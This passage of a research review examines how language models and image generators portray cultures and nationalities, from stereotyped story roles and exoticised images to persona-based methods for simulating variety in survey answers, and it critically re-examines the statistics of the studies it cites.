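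The comparison between languages gives the trade-off more support. English stories had 0.8 cultural inaccuracies on average, while stories in the languages with the least text had 0.4. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to the number of cultural items, whose median was 11 lower in those languages. But 11 is only about a sixth of the average of 69 items per story, while the inaccuracies fell by half. Annotators may also have missed some inaccuracies in those languages because they were correcting the grammar.

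A model with limited information about a place may still face the trade-off between detail and accuracy. For a small town, it can either name a festival and risk getting it wrong, or write about "a festival". Bhagat and colleagues suggest that such a model could request details from the user, offer several versions or decline. Gemini's results suggest that a model with more accurate information can largely avoid the trade-off.

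Gemini also had the highest relatability rating, which fits poorly with the idea that many cultural markers make a caricature. However, the count treats all markers alike, so a stock symbol that every tourist knows counts the same as the local word for grandmother. Readers may tire of stock symbols but welcome local words.

### What citizens say matters

Marking what is wrong with a story doesn't show what it leaves out. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compares what people consider important in their own culture with what models mention when they describe the country. The paper calls a description authentic if its emphasis matches the citizens'.

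The citizens' views come from an earlier survey that asked people which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important, and people answered in their own words. The study covers Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea, and compares these views with model portrayals in four steps.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts the survey answers into topics. A topic's share of all the labels for a country is its importance there.
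2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to 85 prompts about each country, such as "Describe Japan to me". They respond to each prompt five times, which gives 425 descriptions per model and country.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the topics that each description mentions. A topic's share for a model is the number of descriptions that mention it, divided by the total number of mentions of all topics.
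4. The researchers measure how similar the model's shares are to the citizens', using correlation and cosine similarity.

The next table gives the citizens' shares for the most common topics, with the average over all nine countries.

| Topic | Average | Brazil | France | India | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture and physical spaces | 45.2% | 31.7% | 35.7% | 48.4% | 55.6% |
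| Social practices and customs | 14.2% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Cuisine | 7.2% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Values, norms, beliefs and morality | 6.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Communication | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.0% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| Performance and art | 5.9% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Religious rituals | 3.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

Food was ten times as prominent in the French answers as in the Indian ones. But in the Indian stories, food was among the things the models misrepresented most often, though some of the prompts had called for food in the story.

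GPT-4o and Claude matched the citizens' emphasis less closely in countries that were culturally further from the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. Gemini was the closest match in six countries, and GPT-4o was the closest in France, Italy and Mexico. The researchers work at Google and used a Gemini model to identify the topics in all the descriptions, including Gemini's own.

The three models also deviated from the citizens in almost the same way. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues calculated how far each model's share was above or below the citizens' share for every topic in every country. The correlation between any two models' errors was about 0.97. The researchers compare the models' portrayals to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for the way visitors look at a place, and conclude that switching to another model would hardly help.

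### Long descriptions and short answers

Much of this result may come from comparing long descriptions with short answers. One Italian answered "Colosseum, Vesuvius", which counts only towards architecture and physical spaces. A model that writes several paragraphs about Italy will mention food, art, religion and football as well as buildings. If every description mentions all eleven topics, each topic gets a share of one-eleventh, or 9%, so the model will seem to badly neglect architecture even if half its text is about Rome's ruins.

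MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues found that the models covered the topics evenly, like an encyclopedia. They acknowledge that counting mentions does not measure emphasis. They also acknowledge that people and models answered different questions, because they wanted prompts that resembled real requests.

Even coverage could produce the high correlation between the models' errors on its own. Suppose each model gives every topic about 9%, with small random deviations that have nothing to do with the other models. A topic's error is the model's share minus the citizens' share, and the citizens' share is the same for all three models. It also varies much more from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the models' random deviations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected correlation is:

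- correlation between two models' errors = 12² ÷ (12² + 2²) = 0.97

Three models whose only shared bias was a tendency to mention everything would therefore produce the published result, so the figure is weak evidence that the tested models share a tourist's view.

Covering all topics evenly can also make some countries look better represented than others. If a model gave all eleven topics the same weight, its cosine similarity with the citizens' shares would be about 0.71 for Brazil, 0.68 for France and 0.50 for Japan, because Japanese answers were more concentrated on buildings. This could explain part of the decline with distance from the United States, although Gemini's results show that the decline isn't inevitable. The earlier survey included Americans, but they aren't among the nine groups in this study, so it doesn't directly test whether models match American priorities better.

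Citizens named architecture and physical spaces nearly seven times as often as values and norms. Their published answers include the Berlin Wall, the Borobudur temple and the 63 Building, a skyscraper in Seoul. This also weakens the comparison with tourists, in which MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues argue that models concentrate on what attracts visitors and miss the deeper norms that citizens care about. However, the survey's list of topics had no category for history, so the Berlin Wall counted as architecture even if somebody named it because of what happened there. The question may also have steered people towards objects by mentioning artifacts first.

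### Insiders as judges

People from a culture also use its stock symbols. One French respondent named "baguette, the beret, and snails". Another, possibly joking, listed bread, wine, cheese, berets, sailor shirts, moustaches and a complaining tone of voice. If a model had written the second list, many readers would call it a caricature of France.

The two studies gave insiders different tasks. People asked what represents their culture tend to pick things that distinguish it from others, and foreigners often know these things too. People reading a story about an ordinary morning compare it with the mornings they know. A French person could name the beret in a survey and still object to a story in which everybody wears one. Making a model match the survey answers more closely could therefore make its stories worse.

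People from the same culture also disagree, and neither study measures how much this affects its results. In the study of Indian stories, only one annotator read each story. The reader who objected to filter coffee said that many South Indians prefer tea, but a reader from a coffee-drinking family might have found the scene familiar. Another participant rejected the Kashi Yatra, a wedding ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life, as "not a ritual in our culture". Some Hindu communities in southern India do perform it, so the participant may have come from a community that doesn't.

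Some objections were to claims the story did not make. One annotator marked a sentence that only described a woman called Rhea wearing a red silk sari, because the sari is not the traditional dress of Assamese women.

The closest thing to a test of agreement is in the question bank, where two people checking the same question agreed 82.2% of the time about whether the expected answer was correct. This figure doesn't allow for chance. Two checkers who each accepted 90% of the answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The checkers agreed 68.5% of the time about whether a question had only one correct answer, which suggests that local customs often allow more than one.

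The nine-country study averages answers within each country, which hides disagreement. Architecture was the most common topic in Brazil but accounted for less than a third of the labels there. One Brazilian answered "accents", and another named family, education and financial difficulty. A model could match the Brazilian average without describing what mattered to either of them. The researchers could have compared variety as well as emphasis by asking the models the survey question many times and checking how much the short answers differed.

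If several readers from the same town judged the stories, the researchers could see which objections most of them share. The researchers could also include stories by local writers, without saying who wrote them, to find out how many marks those stories receive.

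## Exoticised and subordinate portrayals

Nearly all the readers in Bhagat and colleagues' study came from India, so their marks can't show whether models portray some countries worse than others. A model can also portray a country badly in several ways, and it can correct one while keeping the others. In a collection of hospital stories, for example, Guatemalans might be absent. They might be portrayed as exotic, with a Guatemalan doctor who works under a mango tree beside a bustling market. Or they might be portrayed as inferior, appearing only as patients whom American doctors save.

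### American doctors and Guatemalan patients

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, examined whether 500,000 stories of up to 100 words left out these nationalities or portrayed them as inferior. An earlier team had collected the stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts cover 50 everyday situations, with 15 from school, 15 from work and 20 from friendship, family and romance. Each situation has a neutral version and one in which a character has power over another, or something to give. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each version.

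| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with unequal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School | An American student who excels in science class | An American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class |
| Work | An American doctor who works an overtime shift in intensive care | An American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need |
| Romance | Two American partners who go on a date | An American who pays the bill on a date with a partner |

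Each pair of characters has a dominant and a subordinate role: the star student and the struggling student, the doctor and the patient, the person who pays and their partner. Nguyen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 Mini to identify each character's nationality, so that they counted a Mexican patient but not Mexican food.

Characters with a nationality or heritage other than American appeared in only 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories, or 0.08%. They appeared in 9,050 of the 250,000 stories with unequal power, or 3.6%. In those 9,050 stories, 8,919 had a foreign character in the subordinate role and 145 had one in the dominant role, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. (Fourteen stories had both.)

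This ratio is weak evidence of prejudice, because the prompt had already made the dominant character American. A Mexican character could appear only in the subordinate role, unless the model gave the American Mexican ancestry. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, an earlier version of the study, Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh acknowledge that the prompts don't allow a fair test of which nationalities a model would put in the dominant role. The neutral prompts have a similar problem, since they describe only Americans. Nguyen and colleagues point out that foreigners are rare in these stories, while 14.3% of the American population was born abroad, but there is little reason to mention where a doctor was born in a 100-word story about an overtime shift.

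The roles given to each nationality are more useful evidence, because the prompts left that choice entirely to the models. For each country with more than fifteen characters, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how its characters were distributed over 150 roles (50 neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate), and grouped countries with similar distributions. They used entropy to measure the variety of roles in each group. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common roles that would have the same entropy, which is at most 150.

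| Countries | Equivalent number of roles | Most common role | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | 7 | New employee whom an American software developer mentors | 59.3% |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | 7 | Patient whom an American doctor treats | 57.5% |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | 8 | Patient whom an American nurse treats | 50.5% |
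| Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Cuba, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, UK | 19 | Friend whom an American teaches a new skill | 19.5% |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | 25 | Student who struggles in a foreign language class | 17.7% |

In response to a prompt that required only an American doctor and a patient in need, GPT-4 wrote a story set in a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala. The cardiologist Elizabeth Osborne treats a girl there whose heart is failing. She finds the faulty valve with a modern device she has brought from the United States, improvises a treatment and saves the girl's life. The story doesn't name the girl or describe her beyond her illness.

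French characters made up 12.4% of the foreign characters in the subordinate role, second to Mexicans at 18.4% and just ahead of Indians at 12.2%. A typical French character is someone like Marie, who learns poker from her American friend John, loses, and enjoys the evening. The study counts both Marie and the Guatemalan girl as subordinate, but only the girl's story makes her country look poor and helpless.

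The differences in variety are less clear. The calculation pools the countries in each group, so a group of fourteen tends to look more varied than a group of four. Mexico and China are in the most varied group, and Russia and Ukraine are in the least varied one. The type of role follows wealth more closely, since patients dominate only in groups made up entirely of countries from the Global South. Nguyen and colleagues call the Global South the "Global Majority" and define it as the 135 members of the United Nations' Group of 77.

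Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the United States has had a major military presence in Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam, the four countries whose people American nurses treat in the stories. The grouping used only the roles, not the countries' names or the stories' text. The models may therefore have learned about these places largely from accounts of Americans who went there.

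### What happens when the prompt names another country

The prompts for these stories didn't ask for a Guatemalan, so the stories show what a model adds to a story about Americans rather than how it responds to a cultural prompt. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 Nano wrote 30 stories for every combination of the 195 countries and the 50 prompts where characters have unequal power. The dominant character was now, for example, a star student from Iran or a software developer from Canada.

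Only 172 of the 292,500 stories included a character whose nationality differed from the one in the prompt, and that character was always in the subordinate role. This happened in 21 of the 1,500 stories (1.4%) for the United States and 151 of the 291,000 (0.05%) for all other countries combined. A foreign subordinate character was about 27 times as likely when the prompt named the United States. The Netherlands had the next highest count, with six stories.

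This counts against the idea that models simply flatter whichever country the prompt names. If they did, a star student from Iran should have helped foreigners about as often as an American one did. Immigration doesn't explain it well either, since most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, yet neither country can have had more than six such stories.

The effect seems to have shrunk between the two experiments. GPT-4.1 Nano added foreign subordinates to 1.4% of its stories, compared with 3.6% of the older stories when neutral ones are excluded. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the change of model made little difference, but they compare the 1.4% with 1.8%, which is a share of all 500,000 older stories. Half of those were neutral, and the new experiment had no neutral prompts. The new wording, "from the United States" instead of "American", may also have contributed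 to the drop. The method only finds names of countries and nationalities, so it would miss a patient described only as being from Cairo.

When the prompt named a country in the Global South, the American rescuers mostly disappeared and exotic details took their place. Nguyen and colleagues found that the phrases most distinctive of these stories included "bustling market", "mango tree" and "eyes sparkling", while those for other countries included "final exam" and "coffee breaks". Karim and Lukas, characters in two of the stories, both have the dominant role, but only Karim's city seems backward. He sells insurance in the market in Kabul, where it "was a foreign concept to many", while Lukas, who is from Prague, mentors a new colleague over coffee.

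The lists show which phrases are most distinctive, not how many stories contain them, and a detail such as a mango tree may be accurate. But a separate 2025 study of children's stories by Rooein and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), it found that stories about non-Western children tended to emphasise traditional themes more often than modern ones.

### The same clothes for every activity

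The clearest measurements of exoticism come from image generators. They are evidence about images, and a language model could behave differently. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh and colleagues define exoticism as an overemphasis on certain features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. What distinguishes it from other stereotypes, on their account, is that the features persist whatever else the prompt asks for. They tested for this in three steps:

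1. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produces baseline images of a person from a country, with no activity in the prompt.
2. It then produces 25 images of a person from that country doing each of several things: being at home, being at work, cooking, buying groceries, hiking, and playing tennis, golf or football.
3. The researchers turn the images into embeddings and calculate the average cosine similarity between the activity images and the baseline.

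A high similarity score means the activity barely changed the picture. An American hiker had a similarity of 0.37 to the American baseline because both the clothes and the background changed. The similarity for Papua New Guinea was 0.91 because only the background changed.

| Countries | Average similarity | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, United Kingdom, Australia | 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
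| Thirteen countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania | 0.74 | 0.63 (Colombia) to 0.88 (Papua New Guinea) |

In the images, British people cook in kitchens, wearing aprons and chefs' hats, while Mexicans wear sombreros at home, at work and on the football pitch. Egyptians cook in headgear that the published paper calls turbans and the longer online version calls a nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. The difference matters because some Egyptians do wear turbans, while the nemes is thousands of years out of date. The researchers, who all grew up in India, acknowledge that their readings of the images are subjective. But South Asian participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* similarly complained that images of their region looked frozen in time.

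The score measures how similar the images are, not how foreign they look. If Stable Diffusion put British people in dinner jackets for every activity, Britain would score as high as Egypt. The researchers had to look at the images to see what stayed the same. They also compared the thirteen countries with only three others, all rich and English-speaking, so their results don't show how France or Japan would score. *ViSAGe* (2024), which covers 135 identity groups, does find that images of people from the Global South are consistently more alike across prompts.

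*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) tested DALL-E 3 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 206 nationalities. Each generator made one image per nationality of people cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Alsudais labelled the clothes by hand. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of all images, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. The share was 53.3% for low-income countries, though a country's region predicted the clothes better than its income did.

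These shares aren't compared with how people really dress. Many men in Saudi Arabia wear a traditional robe every day, so an image of a man wearing one in a coffee shop may be accurate, though he is less likely to jog in it. People wore impractical clothing in 15.9% of the sports images, and the rate was higher for the newer generator (18.2%) than for DALL-E 3 (13.6%).

Some of this exoticism enters through the text prompt. OpenAI's system rewrites a user's prompt before DALL-E 3 generates the image, and for a Saudi couple cooking at home it added that they wear "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for images that Alsudais labelled traditional, and in 16.6% of those for other images. Li and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4's descriptions of clothing, so some of the exoticism in the images may come from a language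 model.

The language of a prompt can by itself produce visual clichés. For *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) had native speakers translate requests for pictures of people from 171 cultures. When the requests were in Finnish, a version of Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of the images, often in a snowy forest, although almost none of the requests were for Finnish people.

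### Whether rich countries get off more lightly

Models stereotype rich Western countries too, as the Norwegian and American stories show. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, Italians make up 42% of the foreign characters in dominant roles, and in all but two of those stories they teach someone to cook Italian food.

There is some evidence that the stereotypes are not equally harmful. Being known for crime, for example, does much more damage than being known for good ravioli. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, stereotyped markers are most frequent for countries whose languages have plenty of online text, but the offensive ones mostly concern the Global South. That result relies on *SeeGULL* (2023), a dataset that rates how offensive each stereotype is. The ratings are worst for Sub-Saharan Africa, followed by the Middle East and Latin America, and mildest for Europe.

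The ranking of individual countries is less consistent. In *SeeGULL*, stereotypes of Indians and Brazilians are among the least offensive, along with those of Australians and Japanese. In *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024), a later dataset in more languages, Albania and Rwanda are among the countries with the most offensive stereotypes, and Singapore is among those with the mildest. These ratings measure how offensive the stereotypes are, not how often a model uses them.

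Characters' roles in relationships also differ by country. In the earlier version of their study, Nguyen and colleagues report that 95.9% of the stories with a British character were about friendship, family or romance, compared with 52.0% for Chinese characters and 7.4% for Indian ones. Within those stories, 38.7% of the British characters were romantic partners, compared with 17.0% of the Chinese ones. Multiplying these shares shows that about 37% of all British characters were romantic partners, compared with about 9% of all Chinese ones.

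Two stories generated from the same prompt, about an American who tells a partner to do the chores, differ in tone. In GPT-3.5's story, John playfully throws a dish towel to Kate, his British girlfriend, and they laugh as they wash up together. In PaLM 2's, a man tells his wife, "a Chinese immigrant", to take out the trash and do the dishes because men don't do chores, and she gives in. The researchers chose these examples, which come from different models, so they can't show how common the contrast is.

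Absence is the most unequal of the three harms in this data. The earlier version divides each country's share of the foreign characters by its share of the world's population. Sixteen countries had more than twice their expected share. Seven of these are in the Global South, which is no more than chance would produce, and Ireland ranks second, after Mexico. Another 41 countries appeared with less than half their expected share, and 85% of these are in the Global South, significantly more than chance would produce. Indonesia, one of the most populous countries, is among the five rarest. But world population is an odd baseline for stories set in the United States. Compared with the US immigrant population, Mexico's large share would look less surprising, and Indonesia's small one might too.

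A national average can also hide unequal treatment within a country. The United States had the lowest similarity score in the study of exoticism, but Stable Diffusion showed Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear for every activity, even when the prompt specified caps. *Insidious by Design* (2026) describes a similar division in text about South Africa. Four language models repeatedly placed characters with Black African names in or around townships, the segregated settlements that apartheid created on the edges of cities. The characters were mostly sympathetic, so a test for insults alone would have missed the pattern.

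## Attempts to restore variety within a country

The remedies so far mostly change what a model says about a country on average. Even steering vectors only reduced the loss of variety. Getting the averages right doesn't restore variety either. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models repeat a 2010 experiment, whose data had never been public, on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced the differences between the experiment's conditions reasonably well. But no model matched the real distribution of quantities bought better than a baseline that used the pooled human answers for every condition.

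Abels and colleagues try to correct both the average and the spread of a model's survey answers. They show the two faults in Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models. When it answered as a typical human, it landed among the Catholic countries of Europe on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Naming a country moved it only part of the way towards that country. They also drew 2,000 simulated respondents per prompt for four countries. Real respondents were spread widely across the map, while the simulated ones were so alike that many overlapped.

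Rewording the instruction made only a modest difference. Abels and colleagues tried more than a dozen versions, including an instruction to avoid stereotypes and another not to give neutral, balanced answers. The best version described the task as a social science simulation.

### Personas made from survey answers

Their remedy replaces the typical citizen with many individuals who hold different values. To simulate Moldova, for example, they proceed in four steps.

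1. For each of the ten questions behind the map, a language model writes one sentence for every possible answer. Each sentence starts with "You" and describes a person who gave that answer.
2. The researchers draw real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and combine the sentences that match each respondent's answers. The result is a persona.
3. The model being tested answers a new question as each persona. The researchers record the probability it gives to every option, not just the option it would choose.
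4. They average these probabilities over all the personas to get a prediction for Moldova.

The wording of the sentences affects the predictions. Predictions were better when the model that wrote the sentences was told not to draw conclusions that don't follow from the answer. For instance, it should not infer generally conservative views from opposition to homosexuality, or a strong interest in politics from having voted. A model evidently tends to construct a whole type of person from a single opinion, and stereotyping of nations works the same way.

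Abels and colleagues tested twelve models from the Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, GPT and Gemini families on 35 other questions from the survey. The ten countries were the United Kingdom and nine at the outer edge of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The researchers measured error as the gap between the predicted and the real national average, divided by the length of the answer scale.

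The value personas had a smaller error than the other prompts for most combinations of model and country, and on most of the questions. The other prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom, and the largest gains were for countries such as Ghana, so the difference in accuracy between countries narrowed. Personas based on age, gender and education did worse than the value personas, as did giving the model the ten survey answers as examples instead of turning them into sentences.

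The personas also made the answers more varied than naming the country did, but still much less varied than real people's. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, likewise found that simulated people based on survey answers differed more from one another than those based on demographic details alone.

### Widening the answers without moving the average

A common way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's less likely options more likely. On an answer scale, however, this usually moves the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a correction:

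- new probability of an option ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(β × the option's number)

T is the temperature, and a value above 1 flattens the probabilities. The researchers choose β so that the average does not change. The next table shows the effect when T is 2 on one persona's answer to an invented question with five options.

| Invented figures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
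| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original probabilities | 4% | 90% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 2.05 | 0.46 |
| Higher temperature only | 13% | 61% | 13% | 6% | 6% | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| With the correction | 19% | 65% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Calibration brought the spread of answers much closer to the human spread, even on questions that the researchers had not used to fit the temperature. For each question, they found the best temperature on all the others and then applied it to that question. The national averages stayed the same by design. The researchers did not leave out any countries, so the test doesn't show that a temperature fitted to some countries would suit a new one.

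### What the model adds to the survey data

None of the 35 test questions is among the ten used for the personas, so this method doesn't simply return the data it was given. By contrast, Ziaei, who also built personas from the World Values Survey, discloses that two of that study's test questions were part of an index the personas already contained.

However, about a quarter of Abels and colleagues' test questions are still similar to the ten used in the personas. Four concern religion, and the personas already state how important God is to the person. Others ask about divorce and suicide, while the personas include views on abortion and homosexuality. The test also asks about boycotts and demonstrations, while the personas include signing petitions, and about life satisfaction, which resembles the personas' question on happiness.

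The model infers how someone with these ten opinions would answer other questions, and it may need little information about Ghana to do so. Religious people attend services more often in most countries, so applying a general rule like this to the right mix of Ghanaians would give a better average than asking for "a typical person from Ghana". Consistent with this, adding the nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference. Abels and colleagues take this to mean that the values already contain much of the information that nationality conveys.

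Including the question on political priorities made predictions much better for Japan and Sweden but worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. If the models understood how these priorities relate to other opinions in each country, the extra information should not have made predictions worse.

Abels and colleagues compare their method only with other prompts. Another useful comparison would be an ordinary statistical model, trained on data from other countries to predict the 35 answers from the ten. If it did equally well, the language model would be adding nothing specific to the country. Abels and colleagues cite a study in which prompts containing people's values beat such a statistical model, but that study used only American data.

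The method also requires a recent survey of the country, so it can't help where no survey exists. A user who wants a story set in Ghana can't easily use it either.

In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on survey data. They train a small add-on for each characteristic, such as a country, gender or age group, and combine the add-ons that describe a person. With Llama 3.1 8B, this predicted 48.4% of individual answers correctly, hardly more than the 48.1% from ordinary training on the same survey. But the distribution of its answers was much closer to the real one, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.181 compared with 0.334. Training on survey answers reduced variety in Zhang and colleagues' models, but this result suggests that it doesn't have to.

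### Different people or inconsistent people

The right amount of spread can still come from the wrong source. For a simulated country, the variance has two parts:

- total variance = variance between the personas' average answers + average variance of each persona's own answers

Abels and colleagues' calibration keeps every persona's average the same, so it can only make each persona's answers less predictable, without making one Moldovan persona differ more from another. A persona that answered the same question twice would contradict itself more often. This doesn't matter for predicting how many Moldovans will choose each option, which is the method's purpose, but it does matter if a researcher wants to follow simulated people over time or see which opinions go together.

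In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured this inconsistency in simulated Americans. When real people answered the same questions again after ten days, they moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. People simulated by one of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when the researchers tried to add variety with common methods, such as a higher temperature, an instruction to be diverse or an invented life story.

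Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting differences from others with the same background. They randomly draw how closely the persona follows politics, which values matter most to it, and on which issues it departs from the party line. They then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match published survey results. Qwen's personas changed sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human figure. Compared with other methods at the same level of consistency, this one also best reproduced the correlations between opinions in all six combinations of model and survey. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies didn't have the same effect.

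The results were less realistic with a Gemma model, whose personas changed sides in only 0.4% of cases. All three surveys were American political surveys, so the study doesn't show whether a similar method would work for Moldovans, whose differences may have little to do with political party.

When personas are more detailed, models follow the details too closely. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the characteristics in the persona accounted for 9% to 27% of the variation in real people's answers, depending on the question, but 41% to 92% of the variation in two models' answers. On some questions, such as whether children should learn obedience, the models' answers varied more than people's did. A simulated population can therefore be varied enough overall even though simulated people who share a description differ too little from each other.

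### Asking in several languages at once

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, get more varied answers without survey data. They ask a model the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, translate the answers and pool them. In the basic version, the prompt only tells the model that it is, for example, a Chinese-speaking assistant. The enhanced version adds a description of a named person with a birthplace and a favourite food: an American from New York who likes pizza, a Chinese person from Beijing who likes Peking duck, or a Japanese person from Nagoya who likes shabu-shabu. For comparison, the researchers also use these descriptions with all three prompts in English.

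One task was to agree or disagree with statements about social norms, such as whether it is wrong to keep one's health a secret. The researchers chose statements with which 25% to 75% of human annotators agreed. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if all the answers are the same and highest if they are spread evenly:

- diversity = −Σ p log p ÷ the highest value possible with that number of answers

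Here p is the share of answers in each category. With three answers and two categories, the score is 0 if all three answers agree and 1 if they split two to one. The average score is therefore the share of statements on which the three answers split.

| Model | English, three wordings | English, three unrelated personas | English, three cultural personas | Three languages and cultural personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
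| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 15.0% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8% | 12.2% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 46.9% |

The unrelated personas included a biologist and a nightclub security guard. Using three languages produced more disagreement for every model, although for GPT-4o the cultural personas alone produced almost as much. The jump for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to interpret. A small model may answer differently in Chinese because it understands the question less well, and the researchers checked mathematical accuracy across languages only for the other three models.

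The annotators provide a rough human baseline. If 25% to 75% of people agree with a statement, three people chosen at random will disagree with each other between 56% and 75% of the time. No model's answers differed this often, even in three languages.

The gain also doesn't show whether opinions vary within a country. Suppose a model always agrees in English and Chinese and always disagrees in Japanese. Its answers would split on every statement and get the highest possible score, even though every simulated Japanese person would hold the same opinion. Exaggerating the differences between countries would also raise the score. Adding American and Chinese opinions doesn't help a user who wants a range of Japanese ones, though Wang and colleagues say they want more diversity in general and aren't trying to represent a particular culture.

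The second task, naming people in various professions, shows that added variety can come from wrong answers. GPT-4o's names were more diverse with the multilingual prompts, as expected from pooling three countries' celebrities. But when human annotators looked up 105 of the Chinese names produced by the basic prompts in English, only 77 belonged to someone in the right profession, compared with 92 for prompts in Chinese.

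Using a country's language may also make models' answers more alike across countries that share that language. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), switching from English to Arabic reduced the spread between Arab countries by 33.5% when models answered as observers and by 15.7% when they answered in character.

### Descriptions of British streets

Descriptions can vary in more ways than survey answers, which come from a fixed set of options. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with texts by people. The study used 1,000 photographs from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a website where volunteers post pictures of places with their own descriptions.

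The neutral prompt asked for a brief impression of the scene and mentioned no country. The UK prompt was the same except that it told the model to look at the scene as a person with a background from the United Kingdom. Zhao and colleagues turned all the texts into embeddings and measured two things:

- **Distance from the human text about the same photograph.** The UK prompt reduced this by 0.005 to 0.016 compared with the neutral prompt, to between 0.518 and 0.525. This is an improvement of only about 1% to 3%.
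- **Dispersion, the average distance of the texts from their own centre.** This was 0.734 for the human texts and 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' texts. The figures for the models come from the neutral prompt.

The improvement and the lack of variety were therefore found with different prompts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that moving closer to the human texts did not restore their diversity. This is probably right, since the UK prompt changed the distance so little, but the dispersion of the neutral texts can't show whether naming the country made the descriptions more or less varied. Naming a culture can have either effect. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) had a model produce sets of 20 metaphors for the same concept. Naming a culture in the prompt often made the metaphors less varied, but for some concepts it made them more varied.

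The comparison with people also favours the volunteers. They could write whatever they liked about a place, while the models had to write one paragraph of 55 to 75 words, use only visible evidence and not identify the location. The researchers set the models' temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation. Many people wrote the human texts, whereas each model wrote all 1,000 of its own. A better test of variety within Britain would have several British people and several simulated ones describe the same photograph under the same instructions.

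Another part of the study comes closer to this, although it uses scores instead of descriptions. Zhao and colleagues compared how groups of people differing in gender, age or country judged pairs of street scenes, for example on which street looked safer. They checked whether the models' scores reproduced the differences between the groups. A model's scores favoured the same street for every group in 81.7% of cases, and matched the choices of all the human groups in only 2.2%.
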